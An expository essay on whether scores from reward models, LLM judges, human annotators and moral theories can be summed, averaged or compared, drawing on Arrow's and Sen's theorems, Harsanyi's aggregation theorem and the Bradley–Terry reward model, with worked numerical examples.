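# Comparable scores across reward models, judges and moral theories

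## What must be shared before scores can be added

Score comparability is the question of whether scores from different evaluators mean the same thing, so that one calculation can use them together. An evaluator is anything that scores or ranks options, such as responses to a prompt, AI models or actions. Economists have long asked a similar question about welfare, which is whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The question matters in artificial intelligence because developers often add scores from several evaluators, average them or take the lowest to train and test models. Each of these operations requires the evaluators' scales to have something in common, but what they must share depends on the operation.

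### Four kinds of evaluator

The most familiar evaluators are people, whom developers ask to judge responses for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on human preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model rates highly.

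That second model is a reward model. It gives each response to a prompt a single number, including responses that no person has ever read. Training does not simply push this number as high as it will go. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity that training maximises, averaged over prompts x and responses y, as

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

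Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_base is the model it started from. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from those of π_base. It acts as a penalty, and a larger β weakens it. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(β × the difference in their rewards). With β at 1, a gap of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a gap of ten points by about 22,000.

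The size of the gap between two responses' scores therefore matters, as well as which response scores higher. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that two reward functions that rank all responses the same way lead to the same best model when there is no drift penalty, but may lead to different ones when there is. The choice of unit causes no problem with a single reward model, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, but it does once a second set of scores is added.

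An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Judges and reward models often do the same job. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of training AI agents to respect privacy, used one of each as a source of reward. The judge was given the human annotations for a prompt when it scored new responses to that prompt, while the reward model was trained on annotations from across the training set and didn't see them when scoring. Both compared pairs of responses on a scale from −2 to +2, and a response's reward was its mean margin over the others in its group. Even within one evaluator, taking this mean treats a step from 0 to 1 as equal to a step from 1 to 2.

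Moral theories are evaluators in a looser sense. Someone who is unsure about ethics may have some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several theories that rank the available actions differently. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the case of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the strength of a theory's reasons for an action its choiceworthiness. Their default rule multiplies each theory's choiceworthiness for an action by Alice's credence in that theory, adds the products, and picks the action with the largest total. They defend this rule for theories whose choiceworthiness comes in meaningful amounts that are comparable across theories, and depart from it elsewhere.

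### What one evaluator's numbers carry

Before asking whether two scales match, one has to know how much information each contains. The usual test comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who asked in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) how one can change all the numbers on a scale and still have it serve its purpose. The more changes a scale allows, the less information its numbers contain.

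An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the scores in the same order. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where scores of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 2 and 50. An interval scale allows multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant, x′ = ax + b, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. Differences between scores can then be compared, so one rise in temperature can be twice another, but it is meaningless to call 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive number, x′ = ax.

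By this test an average needs at least an interval scale, whereas the item at the median stays the same under any order-preserving change. Stevens still allowed that averaging ordinal scores often led to fruitful results, and said the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that treating ordinal ratings as interval data, as leaderboards of AI models routinely do, produces systematic inversions in estimated effects that more data does not fix. The two positions can be reconciled, because the spacing of the steps affects only some comparisons. If model A gets at least as large a share of ratings above every cut-off as model B, B's average cannot be higher, however the steps are spaced. But if A gets more of the very high and very low ratings and B more of the middling ones, the spacing decides which average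 is higher.

### Two evaluators and two options

Suppose now that two evaluators both have proper interval scales, and that they score options A and B like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Evaluator 1 prefers A and evaluator 2 prefers B. The scores add up to 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so A wins on the sum. A also wins under a more cautious rule that compares only each option's lowest score, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

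Subtracting 3 from both of evaluator 2's scores leaves −2.5 for A and −1.5 for B. A still has the higher sum, −0.5 to −1.5, but B now has the higher minimum, −1.5 to −2.5. Multiplying evaluator 2's original scores by ten instead gives 5 for A and 15 for B, and B then has the higher sum, 15 to 7.

Both changes are permissible on an interval scale. Evaluator 2 prefers B to A throughout, and the gap between them stays the same size relative to every other gap on evaluator 2's scale. The collective choice therefore changed without any change in the evaluators' opinions.

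Private scales of this sort are easy to find among LLM judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one judge with a five-point scale may use all five values while another, with the same instructions, effectively uses only 3, 4 and 5. Even a single judge can have more than one private scale, depending on the numbers it is given to choose from. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the set of numbers available to a judge and then converted the results to a common range. A shifted range lowered scores by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and by 5.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some other ranges raised scores on other benchmarks.

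### Units and levels

Two kinds of shared meaning would have prevented the reversals. Evaluators have *unit comparability* when a one-point difference means the same thing for all of them. In MacAskill and colleagues' terms, the gap between A and B on one theory is then a definite multiple of the gap between C and D on another. Evaluators have *level comparability* when the same score means the same standing for all of them, so that a 7 from one is higher than a 6 from another.

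The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* follows Stevens's method and defines unit comparability and level comparability by which changes to the scores leave their information intact. Under unit comparability, one may add a different constant to each evaluator's scores, but any multiplier must be the same for everyone. Under level comparability, one may transform the scores in any way that preserves their order, provided that one applies the same transformation to everyone's. Neither property implies the other. If scores on interval scales have both, the only changes allowed are multiplying everyone's scores by the same number and adding the same constant to them.

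Adding a third evaluator, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.2, lets us try more rules on the example. The last change in the table below adds 2 points to every score above 1.1, regardless of which evaluator gave it. This preserves all comparisons of level but does not preserve the common unit.

| Rule | Original scores | Evaluator 2 minus 3 | Evaluator 2 times ten | Same stretch for all | What evaluators must share |
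|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | A | A | B | B | Unit |
| Minimum | A | B | A | A | Level |
| Median | B | A | A | B | Level |
| Majority vote | B | B | B | B | Neither |

In the sum, evaluator 2's private constant adds the same amount to A and B, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The multiplier does affect it, because multiplying evaluator 2's scores by ten is the same as giving that evaluator ten times the weight. "We weighted the evaluators equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units, and the same goes for weighting by Alice's credences.

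An average behaves like a sum only when the same evaluators score every option. If evaluator 1 rates only A and evaluator 2 rates only B, the evaluators' constants no longer cancel, and comparing the two averages means comparing levels. Panels with missing ratings have this problem, which is why *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends a statistical model with a separate term for each judge's severity. Without that term, an LLM scored by a lenient judge can outrank a better one scored by a strict judge.

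The minimum compares one evaluator's score for A with what may be another evaluator's score for B, so score levels must be comparable across evaluators. Its ranking stays the same after the multiplication in the table only because B's lowest score is evaluator 1's zero and all of A's scores are positive; with other numbers, the ranking could have reversed. The median makes the same kind of comparison in the middle of the ordered list of scores. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports a theorem about rules that treat evaluators alike, prefer an option that everyone scores higher, and do not jump when scores change slightly. Among these rules, the only ones whose rankings stay the same under every common stretch are those that compare options by the score at a fixed position in the ordered list: the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest.

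Medians ignore how far out the extreme scores lie, but they still require evaluators to mean the same thing by each grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* makes the point for verbal grades: if people may have very different thresholds for calling something "good", a set of grades contains no more information than the rankings behind it. Counting how many evaluators pass an option requires only that the pass mark mean the same to each. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against the ratings of workers in the relevant occupations, accordingly checks the order of responses, the level of scores and the share of acceptable responses separately.

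A majority vote between two options uses only each evaluator's order, so none of the changes above can affect its result. But it ignores strength of preference, and with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen show that few rules remain for ranking several options when evaluators share neither units nor levels.

### One quantity or different aims

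How we can tell whether two evaluators share a unit depends on what they are doing. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer estimate the same thing, and their readings in ice water and boiling water are enough to convert between them. If both evaluators in the example estimate how accurate an answer is, we can likewise test them on answers of known accuracy, find that evaluator 2 spreads its scores ten times as widely, and divide its scores by ten. We find the shared scale by measurement, and a wrong conversion produces detectable errors.

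Suppose evaluator 1 wants short answers and evaluator 2 wants thorough ones. We can't learn from any set of test answers how much brevity is worth one unit of thoroughness. Multiplying evaluator 2's scores by ten gives evaluator 2 ten times the influence, and whether that is right depends on how much each evaluator's aims should count.

Economists met this difficulty in the 1930s. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote, and economists fell back on each person's ranking. That reaction probably went too far, because some accounts of welfare do make comparisons possible. One could, for example, create a common scale by giving everyone the same top score for their favourite outcome and the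 same bottom score for their least favourite. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* objects that it is not obviously fair to treat a modest person on a diet of cheap food as exactly as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Anyone who uses this scale still has to defend its unit on ethical grounds.

Standard RLHF takes the measurement view. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, it assumes that people's preferences reflect one true reward, apart from noise. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) connects this assumption with epistemic voting, in which voters try to discover a fact and the best voting rule depends on the kind of errors they make. The assumption suits some tasks well. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, which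 better instructions can reduce. When annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, it calls their disagreement "signal" that researchers should record.

The data often do not show whether annotators want different things or some of them have made mistakes. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, all of the annotators may be looking at the same small difference in accuracy, each with a 40 per cent chance of getting it wrong, or six in ten may firmly want one thing and the rest firmly want another. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only such percentages as input, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking the same people twice would help, since firm opinions should repeat and independent errors often would not. Even then, a person who switches may have had no stable preference to report, and according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*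 (2026), the field does not yet have tools to detect this.

People often calibrate an LLM judge by adjusting its scores until they match those of a human panel. This can give the judge's scores a sound unit if the panel members are all estimating the same quantity. But if the members want different things, the panel's average already depends on a choice of how much weight to give each of them, and the calibrated scores reflect that choice.

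## What can be decided when each evaluator has a private scale

Majority voting needs no shared scale, but with three options it may give no usable answer. Suppose three evaluators rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | B | C |
| Evaluator 2 | B | C | A |
| Evaluator 3 | C | A | B |

Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, evaluators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and evaluators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A developer who compares two of the options and then compares the winner with the third will always choose the option left out of the first comparison.

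### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule avoids this kind of trouble. Instead of trying out voting methods one at a time, he wrote down what a rule for combining rankings ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modern version, which has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every combination of rankings that the evaluators could have.
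- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every evaluator prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single evaluator whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how the evaluators rank those two.

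Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions once there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce a cycle.

With two evaluators the proof is short. Suppose evaluator 1 prefers A to B, evaluator 2 prefers B to A, and the rule ranks A and B as tied. Let evaluator 1's ranking be A, C, B and evaluator 2's be B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so the rule ranks A above C. B is tied with A, so it also ranks above C. If C then moves so that the rankings are C, A, B and B, C, A, both evaluators prefer C to A, so C ranks above A and therefore above B. But in both cases evaluator 1 prefers C to B and evaluator 2 prefers B to C, so independence requires the same verdict on B and C. This contradiction means the rule cannot rank A and B as tied.

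The rule therefore has to follow one of them on A and B, say evaluator 1. Suppose evaluator 1 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, and evaluator 2 ranks them B, C, A. The rule puts A above B because it follows evaluator 1 on that pair, and B above C because both evaluators agree. It must then put A above C, although evaluator 2 ranks C above A. So the rule also follows evaluator 1 on A and C, and similar steps extend this to every pair.

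The theorem is about rules that must work for all possible rankings, but some panels never produce a cycle. Suppose an odd number of evaluators disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then always yields a ranking, with the median evaluator's favourite at the top. Another response to the theorem is to give up the ranking and choose at random among the options in the cycle, as maximal lotteries do.

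### Why strength of preference is not enough

Arrow's set-up uses rankings, which leave out how much each evaluator prefers one option to another. In 1970 Amartya Sen restated Arrow's conditions for numerical scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that interval-scale scores alone do not remove the impossibility, and that the scores must also be comparable across evaluators.

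In the running example, evaluator 2's scores of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B keep their meaning under any private rescaling. They could just as well be 0 and 1,000, or 0.499 and 0.501, and a rule has to treat all these pairs alike. Since rescaling can produce any pair of numbers in which B's is higher, the only information left about A and B is that evaluator 2 prefers B. The same is true for evaluator 1, so the rule can use only how each evaluator ranks A and B, as in Arrow's setting.

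Independence rules out using a third option, C, to decide between A and B, even though C would provide information that doesn't depend on the scale. If evaluator 1 scores A at 2, B at 0 and C at −10, the gap between B and C is five times the gap between A and B, and no rescaling changes that ratio. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, note that comparing gains takes at least three measurements, and independence leaves only two. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats such conditions as informational constraints, each of which makes some type of information inadmissible. Because private scales rule out comparing gaps across evaluators and independence rules out comparing them across options, only the order in which each evaluator ranks A and B can be used to decide between them.

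Sharing a zero point doesn't help either, if units stay private and the zero can move. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove this in general. For example, if we subtract 6 from everyone's scores, double evaluator 2's, add 6 to everyone's, and halve evaluator 2's, then evaluator 1's scores return to where they started but evaluator 2's fall by 3. Shared shifts and private multipliers can therefore combine to shift one evaluator's scores without shifting the other's.

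### What a shared unit or shared levels allow

If the evaluators' scores share a unit, options can be ranked by adding those scores. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that this is then the only rule that meets Arrow's domain, ordering and independence conditions, treats evaluators alike, and ranks an option higher whenever some evaluator scores it higher and none scores it lower.

The example shows why. A has scores (2, 0.5) and B has (0, 1.5), with evaluator 1's score first. Each evaluator's scores can still be shifted by a private constant, so we can subtract 0.5 from evaluator 2's scores, which gives A (2, 0) and B (0, 1). An option D with scores (0, 2) would have A's scores with the evaluators swapped, so A and D must tie. D would also beat B, because evaluator 2 scores D higher and evaluator 1 scores them the same. A therefore beats B, in agreement with the sum. According to Roberts (2006),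 in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, weighted sums are also possible without the requirement to treat evaluators alike.

If only levels are comparable, the remaining rules compare the scores at a fixed position in the order from lowest to highest. Roberts explains that this position must be the lowest under a mild equity condition, which requires that whoever has lower utility count for at least as much as whoever has higher utility. d'Aspremont and Gevers derive a refinement, leximin, which compares the lowest scores and, if they are equal, the second lowest, and so on. Sums and leximin are both compatible with all the other conditions in their comparison, and differ only in which comparisons between individuals they need.

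Some judgements are impossible even when evaluators share both units and levels. In an example from Roberts, a rule for two people counts utilities of (10, 10) as exactly as good as (8, 14). Rescaling everyone's utilities around 10 by the same factor is permissible, so the rule must also count (10, 10) as exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). It therefore can't be lenient about small inequalities and strict about large ones unless the scores are tied to some outside standard.

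### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi used choices between gambles to give another argument for summing scores. Suppose evaluator 1 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. The gap between B and C must then be five times the gap between A and B, so A, B and C could score 2, 0 and −10, for example. Scores fixed in this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and they form an interval scale.

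Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the overall ranking. The remaining premise, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto, is that a gamble at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall value of an option x is

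$$W(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x)$$

where u_i is individual i's utility and a_i is a positive weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't let us add scores without comparing evaluators. In the running example, evaluator 1 favours A by 2 points and evaluator 2 favours B by 1. A wins if evaluator 2's weight is less than twice evaluator 1's, and B wins if it is more. Both rankings satisfy Harsanyi's premises. We can drop the weights from the sum only by choosing utility scales that already include them. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

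Mongin (1994) recounts that Sen wanted a foundation for utilitarianism that lets us formulate individual utilities independently and whose weights are invariant. Harsanyi's theorem takes a single set of preferences as given, so it allows the weights to change when the preferences do. Mongin set out to prove a version that covers many sets of preferences at once.

Sen and John Weymark also doubted that utilities derived from gambles measure how well off people are. An order-preserving stretch of those utilities would rank risk-free outcomes the same way, and could be the true scale of well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take Sen's complaint more seriously. They argue that judging whether the theorem bears on utilitarianism requires positing a utilitarian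 scale that does not come from attitudes to risk.

The philosopher Nebel quotes John Broome's position that ethical judgements help to determine the metric of good, so calling one person's benefit greater is partly judging that it matters more. On this view, the weights can't be discovered separately from ethical judgements. Nebel disagrees and leans towards some independent way of comparing people. On either view, the weights have to come from something other than each individual's own ranking of gambles.

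### How a third option sets the exchange rate

Developers who lack a shared unit often compute weights from the scores themselves, usually by standardising them. They subtract each evaluator's mean from its scores and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Moral philosophers call this kind of rule variance voting, and *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) devotes a chapter to it. In Harsanyi's formula, this means setting each evaluator's weight to one divided by its standard deviation.

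The table applies this to the running example, first with only A and B, then with option C added. Evaluator 1's score for C is listed first.

| Options scored | Standardised total for A | Standardised total for B | Worth of one point from evaluator 2, in evaluator 1's points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 | Tie |
| A, B, and C at −10 and 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 11.1 | B |
| A, B, and C at 0 and −10 | 2.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | A |

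With two options, standardising turns every evaluator's scores into +1 and −1. This amounts to a majority vote, which ties because evaluator 1 prefers A and evaluator 2 prefers B. If a third option, C, is added and evaluator 1 gives it −10, the standard deviation of evaluator 1's scores grows from 1 to about 5.2, and the 2-point preference for A shrinks to about 0.4 standardised points. Evaluator 2's 1-point preference for B comes to 2.1, so B wins. If evaluator 2 gives the −10 instead, the preference for B shrinks and A wins.

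No evaluator changed their scores for A and B, and no evaluator prefers C to A or to B in either case. Although C could never win, it determines whether A or B wins. Rescaling each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1 produces the same tie and the same two winners.

Standardised sums give a ranking for any set of scores, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and stay the same when anyone rescales an evaluator's scores. By Sen's result, any rule with these properties must violate independence, so switching to another such formula won't remove the problem. Without a shared unit, normalisation can decide between A and B only by using the scores of other options to set an exchange rate between evaluators' scores.

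### Is independence worth keeping?

One could accept this and drop independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that surprisingly little has been said to justify the condition, and Arrow's own example may not illustrate it. He imagined a candidate who dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on preferences about the dead one. But that example changes the list of options, whereas his condition concerns changes in what people think of them. Standardising is sensitive to both kinds of change, since adding C breaks the tie and rescoring C then reverses the winner.

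Arrow also argued that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The encyclopedia reports Gerry Mackie's reply, which uses the American presidential election of 2000. Independence forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and opinions about him were as observable as any.

A better argument for independence is that rules without it are often easy to manipulate. For example, the Borda rule, which Halpern and colleagues connect to Bradley–Terry reward fitting, awards points by position. With four options, first place might earn four points and last place one. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9. With standardised scores, an evaluator might similarly gain by misreporting a score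 for C, and anyone who can choose which options the evaluators see might gain through that choice.

However, how an evaluator ranks other options contains information about strength of preference. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls imposing independence on every ethical method of aggregation an unfortunate idea. Roberts shows that the Borda rule makes sense as an estimate, because with only rankings we have no reason to expect one step between neighbouring options to be larger than another, so we may as well count the steps as equal.

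Roberts also finds that ordinary sums depend on other options more than they appear to. Suppose we know only that evaluator 1's gain from choosing A over B is larger than evaluator 2's loss, which is larger than evaluator 3's. If the gain is 10 and the losses are 4 and 3, A has the higher sum, but if the gain is 5, B does. To tell these cases apart, we have to measure the gaps against gaps between other options, so even a legitimate shared unit has to be constructed from other options. If we don't use them, the only permissible sums give two evaluators equal weight and everyone else none.

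This suggests a weaker requirement than Arrow's. Other options may help to measure a scale, but the scale should not change whenever the list of options does. A developer could meet this requirement by computing each evaluator's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed reference set, and reusing those values. Adding options would then not change the comparison of A and B. The choice of reference set would still determine the exchange rate between evaluators, and someone would have to justify that choice.

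This remedy is easier to apply when the evaluators are fixed. Susan Hurley, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued that Arrow's unrestricted domain condition is inappropriate for moral criteria, because a given criterion always ranks the same options the same way. A reward model's rankings are also fixed once training has stopped. One set of weights can then be used consistently, but that is no evidence that the weights are right.

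### Can comparisons between evaluators have meaning?

The alternative is to keep independence and find a real common scale. Arrow shared Robbins's doubts about such a scale and saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that someone with a spare concert ticket will ask which friend would enjoy the concert most, and so compares utilities across people. Harsanyi explains how this is possible by supposing that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. A single function V then gives each person's utility from their circumstances and personal characteristics, including upbringing and genetic make-up. We know V only roughly and will often make mistakes, but the comparisons are still meaningful. Harsanyi admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art.

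That answers Robbins well when the evaluators are people, but much less well when they are moral theories or reward models with different training, because these have no common psychology for V to describe. A shared unit for them needs another basis, such as an outside quantity that they all estimate.

The comparison need not be exact to be useful. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) examines cases between full comparability and none. In a later example, which Roberts quotes, Sen says we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without having a precise unit for either. Sen's method ranks one option above another only if it has the higher sum at every exchange rate we consider possible. In the running example, A and B tie when one point from evaluator 2 is worth two of evaluator 1's. If we know that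 it is worth between half a point and one and a half, A wins. The method leaves A and B unranked if we know only that it is worth between one point and four.

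## What a Bradley–Terry reward measures

Before converting a reward model's points into another evaluator's, we need to know what a point means within a single model. This isn't obvious, because most reward models learn from choices between pairs of responses, which contain no scores. Suppose for now that all the choices come from one person, or from people who want the same thing and whose choices differ only by chance.

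### From choices to numbers

The standard method uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each option has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. An option's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the two strengths together, so an option three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. If we write each strength as e to the power of a reward r, the chance that an evaluator prefers response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x becomes

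$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns a gap of any size into a probability. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. For each pair in which someone preferred y⁺ to y⁻, it tries to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

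The loss is 0.69 when the two responses get equal rewards, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

Solving the first formula for the reward gap gives the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The table converts four win rates into reward gaps. Its last two columns divide each gap by the gap at a win rate of 0.6, first for the logistic function and then for a Gaussian alternative.

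| Win rate | Odds | Reward gap | Multiple, logistic | Multiple, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 17.0 | 12.2 |

Raising the win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.31 to the reward gap, more than raising it from 50 to 90 per cent. Large gaps are also the hardest to measure, because an error of one percentage point in the win rate changes the gap by 0.04 between 50 and 51 per cent, but by 0.70 between 98 and 99 per cent.

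### The unit is the noise in choosing

An evaluator who always picked the better response would win or lose every comparison outright, and a small improvement would look the same as a large one. The scale therefore comes from the evaluator's inconsistency. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions that lead to the formula. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives that utility with some personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of the same width b for every response, then

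$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{b}\right)$$

Choices determine only the ratio of the utility gap to b, the width of the noise. Bradley–Terry training in effect sets b to 1, so one point of reward is a utility gap of size b. If the biases are Gaussian instead, the same reasoning gives L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, the alternative in the table.

This unit depends on how carefully people choose. Suppose two evaluators both value one response one unit of utility more than another. The careful one has noise of width 0.5, picks the better response 88 per cent of the time, and yields a reward gap of 2. The hasty one has noise of width 2, picks it 62 per cent of the time, and yields a gap of 0.5. If we added their rewards, the careful evaluator would count four times as much. That could be sensible if both are estimating the same fact, but if they want different things, consistency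 is a poor reason to give one of them more influence.

Published reward models differ far more than this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a measure of occupational bias, based on score gaps, that averages 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another. It concludes that margins are not comparable across models, and treats each model's rewards as an interval scale with an arbitrary unit. In a pure Bradley–Terry fit, the unit is not entirely arbitrary, because doubling every reward changes the predicted win rates and therefore the loss. But developers also use other training objectives, and even a pairwise loss can produce inflated gaps. If a gap of 27 were read as log-odds, it would mean that people prefer one response by about 500 billion to one, which no set of human choices could establish.

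### A constant for every prompt

The loss fixes the unit, at least in principle, but it leaves the zero point free, and there is a separate zero point for every prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt, and define new rewards r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to that prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The loss depends on the rewards only through this difference, so r and r′ fit every dataset of same-prompt comparisons equally well, however large. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, explain that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between items that some chain of comparisons connects. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, no chain connects a poem to a piece of code, so their scores aren't comparable.

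Some uses of rewards are safe from this prompt offset and others are not:

| Use of the rewards | Can a prompt offset change the result? |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt, or picking the best of several | No |
| Comparing two language models' average reward on the same prompts, equally weighted | No |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool of many prompts | Yes |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Yes |
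| Applying a non-linear function to rewards before using them | Yes |

Two models' average rewards can be compared on the same prompts because the offset adds the same amount, the mean of c(x), to both averages. If one model answers different prompts, the two means no longer match.

To illustrate the unsafe uses, suppose the responses to one prompt score 2 and 0, and those to another score 1 and −1. The best two of the four come from different prompts, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts only them. Adding 4 to the second prompt's scores gives 5 and 3. The best two now both come from the second prompt, and the threshold accepts three responses. If the developer also caps rewards at 2.5, both of the second prompt's responses score 2.5, although nobody's preference between them has changed. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024)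 therefore subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt before applying their log-sigmoid transformation.

### Are the offsets meaningless in practice?

A trained model gives each prompt some offset, even though the loss doesn't determine what it should be. That offset might be arbitrary, or it might contain useful information about how good the responses to the prompt are. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The test pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest rewards. With six reward models, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection.

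They then subtracted from every score the model's average reward on separate reference responses to the same prompt. This left each prompt's ranking unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three trained on pairs and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. The pair-trained models' offsets therefore contained information about quality, although the pairwise loss does not require any. A likely reason is that one network scores all prompts, so a feature that marks a bad answer to one prompt also lowers scores on other prompts.

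Still, much of the variation between prompts seems to have no counterpart in human judgement. On the related dataset HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the six models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. Thresholds also transferred badly between the datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 per cent in HelpSteer2.

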